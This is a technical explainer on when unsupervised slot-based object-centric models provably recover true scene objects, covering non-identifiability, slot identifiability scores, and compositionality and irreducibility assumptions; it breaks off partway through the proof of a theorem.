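# When unsupervised slot models provably recover the true objects in a scene

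## Slots, generators and why images alone do not determine the objects

Object-centric representation learning is a branch of machine learning in which models represent an image as a collection of separate objects. These are usually slot models, neural networks that turn an image into a small set of vectors called slots, one intended for each object. In a picture of a red cube and a blue ball, one slot should hold the cube's position and colour, and another the ball's. The training images are unlabelled, so nothing marks where one object ends and the next begins. In experiments the slots often match the objects anyway, and since 2023 several theorems have stated conditions under which they must.

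Other systems now build on slots. SlotFormer predicts how a video will continue by predicting the next value of every slot. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) lists several newer systems that use slots to control an agent, including Slot-MPC, which searches for good actions by simulating their effects on the slots. Errors in the slots therefore become errors in the plan. If one slot holds half of the cube's description and half of the ball's, a plan to move "the cube" does not correspond to any object in the scene.

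### From image to slots and back

An image's latent variables are the quantities that determine it, such as the position and colour of each object. The camera records their effect, not the variables themselves. A true slot is the group of latent variables that belongs to one object in the process that generated the data. An inferred slot is a vector inside a trained model. The theorems are about how inferred slots relate to true slots.

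Most slot models are autoencoders, as *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder $\hat g$ maps an image $x$ to a code $\hat z$, here the inferred slots, and the decoder $\hat f$ maps the code back to an image. (A hat marks whatever the model has learned.) Training adjusts both halves to lower the reconstruction loss,

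$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat f(\hat g(x)) - x\rVert^2,$$

which is the average squared difference between the image that went in and the image that came out. Nothing in this formula refers to objects.

The best-known encoder is Slot Attention, from *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020) by Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. The slots start as random draws from one shared bell curve. In each round, the network scores how well every feature matches every slot. A softmax then turns each feature's scores into positive weights that sum to one across the slots. A larger weight for one slot leaves less for the others, so the slots compete for features. Each slot then averages the features using its weights and updates itself through a small recurrent network. Three rounds were enough in the original experiments.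 All slots share the same parameters and differ only in their random start, so any slot can represent any object.

The usual decoder draws one full image per slot and blends them. In the notation of Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, slightly adapted, this masked decoder is

$$\hat f(\hat z)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k(\hat z)\odot f_{\text{obj}}(\hat z_k),\qquad m_{k,n}(\hat z)=\frac{\exp a_n(\hat z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp a_n(\hat z_j)}.$$

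Here $K$ is the number of slots, $f_{\text{obj}}$ maps a single slot to an image, and $\odot$ means pixelwise multiplication. The softmax turns the scores $a_n(\hat z_k)$ at pixel $n$ into weights $m_{k,n}$. A higher score gives slot $k$ more weight at that pixel, so the slots compete here as well. Each weight depends on all the slots, so the output is not a plain sum of images generated separately from each slot.

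These design choices strongly affect whether slots match objects. On CLEVR6, a set of computer-rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, Slot Attention scored 98.8 out of 100 for how well its grouping of pixels matched the true objects. When Locatello and colleagues replaced the attention module with an ordinary network that computed the slots directly, the score fell to 60.4. Something besides the reconstruction loss must therefore be making the slots correspond to objects. The score measures only how the model groups pixels, though, and a model can outline the cube perfectly while the cube's slot contains information about the ball.

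### The generator

To prove anything about recovery, one needs a precise account of where the images come from. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, use

$$x = f(z),\qquad z = (z_1,\dots,z_K),\qquad z_k\in\mathbb{R}^M.$$

Each $z_k$ is a true slot with $M$ latent variables, and the generator $f$ is the unknown function that renders the scene from these slots. For example, if a scene has three objects with four properties each, $f$ turns twelve numbers into thousands of pixels.

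Brady and colleagues assume that $f$ is a diffeomorphism onto the set of possible images. This means that $f$ is smooth, that two different settings of the latent variables never give the same image, and that the way back from image to latent variables is smooth too. The image then contains everything there is to know about $z$, and anyone who knew $f$ could read the latent variables off. (Two identical objects already break this assumption, since exchanging them leaves the picture unchanged.)

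Every theorem also uses the terms Jacobian and support. The Jacobian of $f$ is a table with one row per pixel and one column per latent variable. Each entry is the rate at which that pixel changes when that latent variable changes slightly, so a zero means that the pixel does not respond to slight changes in the latent variable in that scene. The table varies between scenes because a ball affects different pixels when it is in a different position. The support is the set of latent values that can occur in the training data. If two balls are never both high in the training images, the support excludes that combination, however many images there are.

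### A second code for the same images

Suppose training has gone perfectly. The decoder equals the true generator $f$, and the code equals the true latent variables $z$. Now take any bijection $v$ of the latent space, that is, any one-to-one map with an inverse, and build a different model with

$$\hat f = f\circ v,\qquad \hat z = v^{-1}(z).$$

Its output is $\hat f(\hat z) = f(v(v^{-1}(z))) = f(z) = x$, so the new model reconstructs every image exactly as well as the old one. Lachapelle and colleagues use this argument to introduce the problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability, where several models fit the data equally well but give different accounts of what produced it.

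Two balls are enough to see the damage. Let the only latent variables be their heights, 0.2 for the left ball and 0.8 for the right, with one slot for each. The second model stores the sum of the heights, 1.0, in one slot and their difference, left minus right, in the other, which is −0.6. Its decoder begins by undoing the arithmetic:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.0-0.6)=0.2,\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(1.0+0.6)=0.8.$$

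It then draws the balls as before. Both models have zero reconstruction loss on every image, but neither slot in the second model describes a single ball. Raising the left ball to 0.3 changes both slots, to 1.1 and −0.5. Changing the first slot from 1.0 to 1.2 while keeping the second fixed raises both balls, to 0.3 and 0.9.

The loss is the same for both codes, so neither a bigger network nor more images would help. If training does end at the right code, something other than the loss must be the reason.

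Some choices of $v$ are harmless. If $v$ only swaps the slots, or converts a height from centimetres to inches, each slot still describes one ball. All the theorems allow such changes, since their guarantees hold only up to a reordering of the slots and an invertible relabelling inside each.

### Independence does not repair this

One old way to choose among codes is to require statistical independence, which means that the value of one code number gives no information about the others. If the heights of the two balls are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, their sum and difference are not independent, because a sum close to 0 forces the difference to be close to 0. A learner that required independence would therefore reject the mixed code.

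When the generator is linear, this reasoning holds in general. The method built on it, independent component analysis (ICA), recovers the latent variables up to order and scale if at most one of them has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Gaussians are the exception because a cloud of independent Gaussian variables with equal variance looks the same after any rotation, so the data do not determine the original axes (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*).

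Images are not linear in the positions of objects, and for nonlinear generators the idea fails outright. The statistician Georges Darmois found the reason in 1952. Given any two variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, define

$$g(\xi_1,\xi_2)=P(x_2<\xi_2\mid x_1=\xi_1).$$

This is the rank of $x_2$ among all cases that share the same $x_1$. For every value of $x_1$, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the rank carries no information about $x_1$. For the balls, we keep the sum of the heights and replace the difference with its rank among all scenes with the same sum. The two new numbers are independent, but each still depends on the heights of both balls. We could equally have started from any other smooth combination of the heights.

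Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) generalised the construction in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* and proved that an unrestricted generator always allows infinitely many solutions with independent components. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that, if independence is the only criterion, any observed variable could be taken for a true component.

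Two years before Slot Attention, its first author had put the same difficulty in a form that machine learning researchers could not easily ignore. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, consider any set of two or more independent latent variables with a probability density. They prove that infinitely many bijections of the latent space leave the distribution exactly as it was and yet make every new variable depend on every old one, almost everywhere. The proof builds such a map in four steps, and the two balls can go through them:

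1. Replace each latent variable by its rank. The heights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the ranks are again 0.2 and 0.8.
2. Convert each rank to the matching point on a standard bell curve. This gives −0.84 and 0.84.
3. Apply a rotation or reflection that mixes all the coordinates. The sum and the difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$, will do, and they come to 0 and −1.19.
4. Undo the first two steps. The new code is 0.50 and 0.12.

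Raising the left ball to 0.3 moves the code to 0.59 and 0.17, so both numbers respond to one ball. Yet over the whole data set, the new numbers are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, like the true heights. Step 3 uses the Gaussian symmetry that makes linear ICA fail, and the other steps extend it to non-Gaussian latent variables. No statistic of the images or the code can distinguish the two models. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that this remains true with infinite data, whereas even simple supervised methods such as nearest-neighbour classification would then find the right answer.

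The theorem covers only independent latent variables, but a more general result holds. Assuming any other fixed distribution for the latent variables still does not let the images determine them, as long as the generator is unrestricted and the images are independent draws. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) proves this. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, trace the result to Darmois, whose method produces independent components even from dependent latent variables.

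Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments, training more than 12,000 models on seven data sets with six methods that all push the code towards independence. They scored how well the code separated the true factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They could not identify the good runs without labels. Settings chosen on one data set and reused on another, under a different score, matched or beat a random choice in 54.9% of trials, only slightly better than chance. None of the six methods uses slots, so these results are evidence against independence penalties but don't show how well slot decoders work.

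### Two ways out

The impossibility results concern arbitrary generators, and Locatello and colleagues note that real ones may have structure a learner can exploit. The argument with $v$ works only if $f\circ v$ is an acceptable decoder and $v^{-1}(z)$ is an acceptable code. Lachapelle and colleagues accordingly distinguish strategies that restrict the decoder from those that restrict the distribution of the latent variables. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) still sorts the literature on nonlinear ICA in much the same way.

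Restrictions on the latent variables' distribution usually rely on extra observations. In a video, one can require each latent variable to be independent of the others' past and present values. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, every time lag adds constraints that a Darmois-style code would have to satisfy, and under suitable conditions only the true variables satisfy them all. A label for the recording session or environment can serve the same purpose. For still images, *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention* (Kori, Locatello and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that the slots follow a mixture of Gaussians.

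Restricting the generator is also an old idea. The 1999 paper showed that for two latent variables, the solution is unique up to a rotation if the generator preserves angles and meets some further conditions. But a restriction can easily be too strong. If the columns of the Jacobian have length one and are orthogonal to one another everywhere, then $f$ must be a linear map plus a constant, which is too simple to generate interesting images.

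For scenes made of objects, an assumption about the generator is more attractive than assuming independent slots, because objects tend to occur together. Brady and colleagues give the example of a coffee cup, which makes a table more likely to be present even though the two are separate objects. Properties also occur together, and *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of "apple" and "red". A learner that rewards independent slots would penalize the correct description of a kitchen, since the cup's slot predicts the table's. An assumption about rendering avoids this problem because a given pixel normally shows either the cup or the table, however often they appear together. Brady and colleagues therefore allow any dependence between objects and require only that every combination of latent values be possible, and Lachapelle and colleagues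 weaken even that requirement.

*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) gives a further reason. Training images do not show how the generator behaves on combinations of objects that never occur in them, and only a restriction on the generator's form can determine that behavior.

In the ball example, a decoder that draws the left ball from the sum and the difference must use both slots at every pixel along the ball's edge. Requiring each pixel to depend on at most one slot rules out that decoder and therefore the mixed code. It is less clear whether the masked decoder is restrictive enough, because its normalised weights let every slot influence every pixel. For a proof, the true generator must obey the same restriction as the learned decoder. Otherwise the learner will discard the correct code along with the mixed ones.

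## What counts as recovering an object, and how recovery is scored

A theorem about recovery needs an exact definition of which codes count as correct. Brady and colleagues gave one in 2023 and called it slot identifiability. It formalizes the two harmless changes from the previous section, reordering the slots and relabelling each slot's contents.

### The definition

The encoder turns an image $x=f(z)$ into inferred slots $\hat z=\hat g(f(z))$. It slot-identifies the true slots if, for every true slot $k$, there is exactly one inferred slot $j$ and a diffeomorphism $h_k$ such that

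$$\hat z_j = h_k(z_k)\qquad\text{for all } z.$$

Since $h_k$ takes only $z_k$ as input, inferred slot $j$ doesn't change when other objects do. Since $h_k$ is invertible, slot $j$ also contains all the information about object $k$. The condition "for all $z$" rules out a slot that describes the cube in one scene and the ball in the next.

For two balls with one height each, the Jacobian of the map from true to inferred slots makes the difference visible. Below, the left table belongs to a correct code that swaps the balls (stars stand for non-zero entries), and the right one to the code from the previous section that stores the sum and the difference of the heights:

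$$\begin{pmatrix}0&*\\ *&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\ 1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

When each object has several latent variables, the stars become blocks. Lachapelle and colleagues use "local disentanglement" for the case where every scene has such a block pattern, but the pattern, or the relabelling behind it, may differ between scenes. Slot identifiability is the global version, in which both stay the same across scenes.

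In 2024 Brady and colleagues wrote the definition from the decoder's side. If one relabels and reorders the true slots and feeds them to the learned decoder, the original image must come out:

$$\hat f\big(h_1(z_{\pi(1)}),\dots,h_K(z_{\pi(K)})\big)=f(z),$$

where $\pi$ is the reordering. The two versions agree as long as encoder and decoder invert each other.

The definition doesn't specify which slot holds which object. In the model of Locatello and colleagues, the slots are interchangeable, so a program that uses the cube's slot has to search for it. The order of the slots can also change from image to image. Strictly, the definition requires the same order for every image, but one of the scores below allows the order to vary on image data by matching slots to objects separately for each image.

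The definition also leaves open which coordinates a slot uses. Suppose two balls move in a plane, an example from Lachapelle and colleagues. A slot that stores $x+y$ and $x-y$ for the first ball is as correct as one that stores $x$ and $y$. The definition also allows this kind of mixing when one of the latent variables is a colour. A slot may store height plus hue and height minus hue, so that changing one number both moves the ball and recolours it. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) describes standard Slot Attention as prone to mixing an object's identity with its position, scale and rotation. A variant called Invariant Slot Attention counters this by giving each slot its own coordinate frame.

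### Masks, single latents, affine maps and repeated runs

Papers on slot models usually report how well the model outlines objects. *TSA* (2026), a paper on slots for video, uses two of the standard scores. The foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI) measures whether pixels from the same object fall in the same slot, corrected for chance and using only pixels that belong to true objects. Mean best overlap (mBO) is the average overlap between each true object and the predicted mask that fits it best, where overlap is the area the two masks share divided by their combined area.

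Perfect masks are compatible with slots that leak. Take the balls at heights 0.2 and 0.8 again, but give each slot room for two numbers:

- Slot 1 holds (0.2, 0.8).
- Slot 2 holds (0.8, 0.2).

The decoder draws the left ball from the first number in slot 1 and the right ball from the first number in slot 2. It never uses the second numbers. Both outlines are exact and the reconstruction loss is zero, yet each slot contains the heights of both balls. A network that uses slot 1 to predict the left ball's motion could learn to rely on the right ball's height. Brady and colleagues (2023) suggest that this may explain why popular models segment well despite having more latent dimensions than the theory permits, and they found signs of it in trained models.

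Bad masks are more informative than good ones. *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures* (2022) describes models that group pixels mainly by colour and make little use of shape. One slot may then hold pieces of several objects, and a single object may be split across several slots. In such cases, a low mask score correctly indicates that the decomposition is wrong.

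Much work on nonlinear ICA tries to recover each latent variable separately, up to order and an invertible transformation of each one. This is stronger than slot identifiability, unless every object has only one latent variable, in which case the two are equivalent. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) distinguish recovering each variable separately from recovery up to an affine map, $\hat z=Az+b$ with an invertible matrix $A$. Affine recovery neither implies slot identifiability nor follows from it. For example, the sum and difference of two balls' heights are an affine map of the heights, but each mixes the two balls. Storing the cube of each height keeps the balls separate, but the map is not affine.

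Agreement between training runs does not show that they recovered the true slots. Two runs that both recover the true slots must agree up to order and relabelling, because one can undo the first run's relabelling and apply the second's. But two runs that both learned the sum and the difference would agree just as well.

### Scores computed from the slots

Testing the definition directly requires the true latent values, so researchers use artificial images generated from values they chose. Computing the slot identifiability score (SIS), from the 2023 paper by Brady and colleagues, takes four steps.

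1. For every pair of an inferred slot and a true slot, train a regressor (often called a probe) to predict the true slot from the inferred one. It has to be nonlinear, because $h_k$ may be any smooth invertible map. Brady and colleagues used kernel ridge regression on numerical data and five-layer networks on images.
2. Measure each prediction by $R^2$, which is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the true values. A perfect prediction gets 1, and always guessing the average gets 0. For a categorical property such as shape, accuracy takes the place of $R^2$.
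3. Match each inferred slot to one true slot so that the total $R^2$ is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this matching without trying every order, of which seven slots already have 5,040.
4. From each slot's matched $R^2$, subtract the highest $R^2$ that the same slot reaches on any object it was not matched with. Average over the slots.

Here is an invented table of $R^2$ values for a scene with a cube and a ball:

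| | Cube | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Slot A | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Slot B | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Matching A to the cube and B to the ball gives a total of 0.40, and the reverse gives 1.86, so A goes with the ball and B with the cube. Slot A then scores $0.96-0.30=0.66$ and slot B scores $0.90-0.10=0.80$. The SIS is their average, 0.73. Slot A describes its own object better than slot B does, but it scores lower because it carries more information about the other object.

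The Latent Matching Score (LMS) of Lachapelle and colleagues stops after the third step. For the table above, it is the average of 0.96 and 0.90, or 0.93. When each object has a single latent variable, they replace $R^2$ with the absolute Spearman correlation, which compares ranks. This fits the theory because an invertible continuous function of one variable either always rises or always falls, so it preserves or reverses the ranks. For objects with two latent variables, they use the $R^2$ of a regression tree at most ten levels deep.

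Without the subtraction, the LMS cannot penalise a slot for containing information about a second object. This mattered little in the experiments of Lachapelle and colleagues, because their models had exactly as many latent dimensions as the data. If the encoder is smooth and invertible and a one-number slot fully determines the height of its ball, the slot cannot also contain information about the other ball. The subtraction becomes important when slots have more dimensions than they need, as they do in most models used in practice.

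On images the SIS needs two more adjustments, both because the slot order varies. While the probe trains, the Hungarian algorithm picks a new matching for each image, namely the one with the lowest prediction error. But this freedom can make a second object look predictable even when the slots are perfect. Brady and colleagues therefore run the same procedure on the true slots. They take the resulting second-best score as a baseline $b$ and rescale every score $s$ to

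$$r(s)=\frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

The SIS is the rescaled average matched score minus the rescaled average second-best score, and the subtracted part counts as zero if it is negative. With the table's values of 0.93 and 0.20 and a baseline of 0.10, the SIS would be $0.92-0.11=0.81$.

### Scores computed from the decoder

In 2024 Brady and colleagues tried the SIS on CLEVR6 and got inconsistent results, which they attributed to unstable matching, so they used the decoder's Jacobian instead. For each pixel and each slot, they sum the absolute values of the pixel's derivatives with respect to the numbers in that slot. Their first score, J-ARI, assigns each pixel to the slot with the largest sum and uses the adjusted Rand index to compare this grouping with the true objects. Earlier work had grouped pixels by attention weights, whose meaning differs between architectures.

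J-ARI uses only which slot has the largest total at each pixel. The second score, the Jacobian Interaction Score (JIS), also accounts for the other slots' totals. It divides each slot's total at a pixel by the sum across slots, takes the largest share, and averages that share over pixels. For example, a pixel with totals of 3 and 1 for two slots contributes 0.75. The JIS reaches 1 only if no pixel responds to more than one slot.

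J-ARI and JIS can differ widely. On CLEVR6, a model with a Slot Attention encoder and a Transformer decoder, which lets any slot contribute to any pixel, scored a J-ARI of 95.4 out of 100 but a JIS of 63.1. It grouped the pixels nearly correctly, but more than one slot had a large influence on the same pixels. A perfect JIS is not always the aim, because objects in CLEVR6 reflect one another and a faithful decoder has to let two slots affect some pixels. The model with the best JIS on CLEVR6, 95.3, failed to reproduce the reflections.

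The SIS and the LMS cannot be computed for photographs, which come without true latent values. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, have a language model answer questions about a photograph from its slots. Wrong answers get no credit. A correct answer is scored by the overlap between the relevant objects and the masks of the slots that most influenced it, so a correct answer drawn from the wrong slot scores low. The score measures whether slots are useful and their masks cover the right objects, but not whether one object's slot also contains information about another object.

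### Where the scores mislead

The two-ball example is simple enough to score by hand. The table assumes perfect probes and unlimited data. The balls' heights are independent and uniformly distributed in the first three rows, and normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8 in the last row.

| Code | Matched $R^2$ (LMS) | Second-best $R^2$ | SIS | JIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One height per slot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
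| Sum and difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both heights in each slot, second one unused | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One height per slot, correlated balls | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1 |

Only the SIS detects the leaking code in the third row. The decoder's output does not depend on the unused numbers, so their entries in its Jacobian are zero and the JIS is perfect. Brady and colleagues do state that the Jacobian shows what a slot encodes when the encoder and decoder invert each other, a condition that unused numbers violate. The SIS, however, gives both the second and third rows 0, although their faults are quite different. Reporting the matched and second-best scores separately helps distinguish them.

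The LMS has a floor well above zero. An even mix of two independent balls scores 0.5 with $R^2$ and 0.70 with the Spearman correlation.

Correlation between objects distorts the subtracted term, as the last row shows. The code is flawless, but the left ball's height predicts the right ball's with an $R^2$ of $0.8^2=0.64$, so the SIS falls to 0.36. Brady and colleagues therefore dropped the subtraction in their 2023 experiments with dependent slots and reported only the matched score. This did little harm because their models had no spare dimensions. For an ordinary slot model trained on kitchens, where cups and tables occur together, the matched score alone would not detect a leak. Rescaling by the true slots' own second-best score would restore the flawless code's score to 1, but the formula divides by a number close to zero as the correlation approaches 1.

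Correlation between latent variables can also raise the score of a bad code. Joshi and colleagues prove that the mean correlation coefficient, which is the LMS for single latent variables, approaches 1 for a thoroughly mixed code as the latent variables become perfectly correlated. A similar effect may have raised the score of the non-additive decoder that Lachapelle and colleagues trained for comparison. It scored 53.9 out of 100 when two balls moved independently, close to the 50 that an even mix would score, and 78.1 when the second ball's position depended on the first's.

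Every score based on a regressor, or probe, depends on which one is used. Singh and colleagues note that such a score reflects how easily the probe can extract information as well as whether the information is there. A tree ten levels deep can output at most 1,024 different predictions, which is ample for one ball in a plane but coarse for an object with many properties. A weak probe lowers the matched score, so a correct code that is hard to decode looks like a failure. It also lowers the second-best score, which makes a real leak look small. An SIS therefore has a clear meaning only if the type of probe is stated.

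The number of labelled images also matters. When Joshi and colleagues replaced the code with pure noise and used only two samples per code dimension, the mean correlation coefficient was still 0.83, because the matching step picks the best of many chance correlations. They advise against using that score with fewer than about ten samples per code dimension. $R^2$ on held-out data stayed near zero throughout.

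## Generators in which each pixel belongs to one object

In 2023 Brady and colleagues proved the first theorem of this kind, which rests on two assumptions about the true generator. Compositionality prevents two slots from drawing the same pixel, and irreducibility prevents one slot from holding two objects.

### Disjoint sets of pixels

For a scene with latent values $z$, let $I_k(z)$ be the set of pixels that respond to slot $k$:

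$$I_k(z)=\Big\{\,n:\ \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k}(z)\neq 0\Big\}.$$

Here $f_n$ is the value of pixel $n$. The generator is compositional if, for every scene $z$ and every pair of different slots $k$ and $j$, the sets $I_k(z)$ and $I_j(z)$ have no pixel in common.

Like the Jacobian, these sets change from scene to scene. Below are the Jacobian rows of four pixels in two scenes with a cube and a ball. The first two columns are the cube's latent variables and the last two are the ball's:

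$$\begin{pmatrix} *&*&0&0\\ *&*&0&0\\ 0&0&*&*\\ 0&0&*&*\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&*&*\\ 0&0&*&*\\ *&*&0&0\\ *&*&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In the left scene the cube covers the upper two pixels, and in the right scene the ball does. Sorting the rows by object turns either table into two separate blocks, but the resulting order of the rows differs between scenes. Much of the earlier work on sparse Jacobians fixed in advance which latent variable affects which output, an assumption that would suit objects that never move.

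Some older image models have the same structure. In the "dead leaves" model, objects overlap and each pixel takes its value from the foremost object covering it. Tangemann, Schneider and colleagues composed aquarium scenes this way in *Unsupervised Object Learning via Common Fate* (2021). Real images violate compositionality at reflections, transparent surfaces and the borders where objects overlap. In 2024 Brady and colleagues restated the assumption as an interaction order of zero and called it overly restrictive.

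### Counting what a group of pixels needs

Compositionality alone doesn't ensure that a slot holds only one object. A generator could draw a cup from the first half of a slot and a spoon from the second half, and still no pixel would depend on more than one slot.

To exclude this, Brady and colleagues use the rank of a group of Jacobian rows. The rank is the number of rows that are not combinations of the others. It is also the number of independent latent quantities that visibly affect those pixels when they change slightly. A generator is irreducible if, in every scene and for every slot $k$, each way of dividing $I_k(z)$ into two non-empty groups $S_1$ and $S_2$ gives

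$$\operatorname{rank} J_{S_1}+\operatorname{rank} J_{S_2}>\operatorname{rank} J_{I_k},$$

where $J_S$ stands for the rows that belong to the pixels in $S$. The left side can never be smaller than the right, as Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, point out, so the condition only rules out equality.

Take a bright bar on a dark background, with its horizontal position and its brightness as latent variables. When the bar moves right, its left edge darkens and its right edge brightens. Four of its pixels might have these rows, with position in the first column and brightness in the second:

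$$\text{left half: }\begin{pmatrix}-3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{right half: }\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each half has rank 2 because it determines both position and brightness. All four rows together also have rank 2. Describing the halves separately takes 2 + 2 = 4 numbers, but describing the whole bar takes only 2, so the halves share information. Four pixels can be divided into two groups in seven ways. The ranks of the two groups add up to 3 in five cases and 4 in the other two, always more than 2, so the bar is irreducible.

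Now let one slot hold two lamps, each with its own brightness:

$$\text{left lamp: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{right lamp: }\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Each lamp has rank 1 and the pair has rank 2. Since 1 + 1 = 2, the slot is reducible and holds two objects.

The division can still be detected from the ranks if the slot instead stores the sum and the difference of the two brightnesses. The rows become $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and $(1,\,1)$ for the left lamp, and $(0.5,\,-0.5)$ and $(1.5,\,-1.5)$ for the right. Every pixel now depends on both numbers, so checking which numbers affect which pixels would miss the division, but each lamp's rows still have rank 1 and the rows of both lamps together have rank 2.

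Under this definition, an object with $M$ latent variables that appears in only $M$ pixel values is always reducible, because $M$ rows of rank $M$ are linearly independent. A distant car that covers a few pixels may therefore fail the irreducibility condition, although the same car nearby satisfies it.

### Is this what we mean by an object?

The table applies the rank condition to cases where people have intuitions about what counts as one object. Each part is assumed to cover many pixels and to be irreducible by itself.

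| Scene | Ranks of the parts | Joint rank | Number of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy figure: body (position), hinged arm (position and angle) | 1 + 2 | 2 | One |
| Cup glued to a saucer, each with its own colour | 2 + 2 | 3 | One |
| Loose cup beside a saucer, each with its own position and colour | 2 + 2 | 4 | Two |
| Two people who always appear together, each with a position and a coat colour | 2 + 2 | 4 | Two |
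| Two movable lamps on one dimmer switch | 2 + 2 | 3 | One |

The toy is one object because the arm goes wherever the body goes, even though the arm can also swing by itself. Grouping pixels by their observed motion often gives a different answer. *Common fate* is the Gestalt principle that people tend to see elements that move together as one thing. *Bootstrapping Objectness from Videos by Relaxed Common Fate and Visual Grouping* (2023) describes how this principle fails on a human body. The limbs move at different speeds, so a method that groups by speed finds only the main moving part.

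The rank condition can also merge things that most people would call separate objects. When a person walks a dog on a taut leash, the leash's pixels depend on the positions of both, which ties their latent variables together. The generator isn't compositional if the dog and walker have separate slots, but it is irreducible if they share one. The theory therefore treats the dog, leash and walker as a single object.

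Whether the cup and saucer count as one object depends on the training data. If the cup sits on the same spot of the saucer in every image, one position describes both, and the correct slot contains both, whether or not they are glued together. Human infants seem to make a similar distinction. *Principles of Object Perception* (Spelke, 1990) reviews experiments in which three-month-olds perceived two adjacent, stationary objects as one unit even when they differed in colour, texture and shape. When one object moved relative to the other, young infants perceived two, even if the objects touched throughout. Adults also used colour, texture and form to find the boundary.

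A shared mechanism differs from a statistical correlation. Suppose the two people appear in every image and their positions have a correlation of 0.99. The ranks stay the same, because the Jacobian describes how the generator responds to a change, however rare that change may be. Brady and colleagues chose a non-statistical condition for this reason. Some earlier work defined objects by statistical dependence between pixels, which would tend to merge a cup with its table. Brady and colleagues instead use the principle from causal inference that natural processes consist of modules that do not influence or inform one another. In this example, the modules are the processes that render each person.

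But if the correlation is perfect, as when two people stand exactly one metre apart in every image, one person's position determines the other's, and the pair counts as one object. The theorem still applies when the correlation is 0.999, but a learner with a finite number of images might have trouble separating the two people, since very few images would show them moving apart.

The lamps are a harder case for the definition. They can stand at opposite ends of a room and move separately, yet the shared dimmer makes them one object. Spelke proposes that infants find objects through four principles:

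- **Cohesion:** an object moves as a connected whole.
- **Boundedness:** different objects move separately.
- **Rigidity:** an object tends to keep its size and shape as it moves.
- **No action at a distance:** objects tend to act on each other only on contact.

The lamps fail the test of cohesion, but irreducibility does not require an object's parts to touch, or the information they share to be about motion. Brady and colleagues relate their condition to common fate and to "Spelke objects" by taking location as the shared information. If the shared information is colour or texture, the condition resembles another Gestalt principle, that people group similar-looking items. The infants Spelke studied did not group surfaces by similarity, so the mathematical condition is broader than her idea of an object. It would also assign a shadow on a plain floor to the object that casts it, since both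 depend on the object's position.

In *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) use a definition closer to Spelke's, in which an object is a group of pixels that reliably moves together when something pushes on it. They train a model to predict motion in videos, apply a "virtual poke" to one point of a still image, and record which other pixels the model predicts will move. They repeat this with many different pokes because an articulated body can respond in several ways. Irreducibility also concerns hypothetical changes rather than the motion in a particular video, but a latent variable may change something's colour, whereas a poke can only move it. A wall that comes in many colours can be an object for Brady and colleagues, while Venkatesh and colleagues removed walls and other immovable things from their benchmark.

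### Theorem 1 and its proof

Suppose the true generator $f$ is a diffeomorphism that is compositional and irreducible. Suppose also that the encoder $\hat g$ is a diffeomorphism onto a latent space with the same number and size of slots, and that its inverse, the learned decoder $\hat f$, is compositional. Theorem 1 then guarantees that $\hat g$ slot-identifies the true slots. The learned decoder doesn't have to be irreducible.

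The proof assumes, for contradiction, that one inferred slot draws parts of two objects, and shows that the model would then need more latent dimensions than it has. For example, in a scene with a cube and a ball, each object has a position and a colour, and the model has two inferred slots with two latent dimensions each.

**Ranks are the same in both descriptions.** Let $h$ be the map from true slots to inferred slots. The decoder reproduces every image, so $f=\hat f\circ h$, and the chain rule gives for any group of pixels $S$

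$$J_S f(z)=J_S\hat f(\hat z)\;J h(z).$$

Because $Jh(z)$ is invertible, multiplying by it leaves the rank unchanged. So every group of pixels needs the same number of latent dimensions in the true and the inferred slots, even though the two may divide the latent information differently.

**Each slot has a fixed capacity.** Since $f$ is invertible, its Jacobian has rank 4. The cube and the ball have two columns each and share no pixels, so the rows for each object's pixels must have rank exactly 2. The rows for the pixels that the decoder draws from one inferred slot have rank at most 2, because that slot contains only two numbers.

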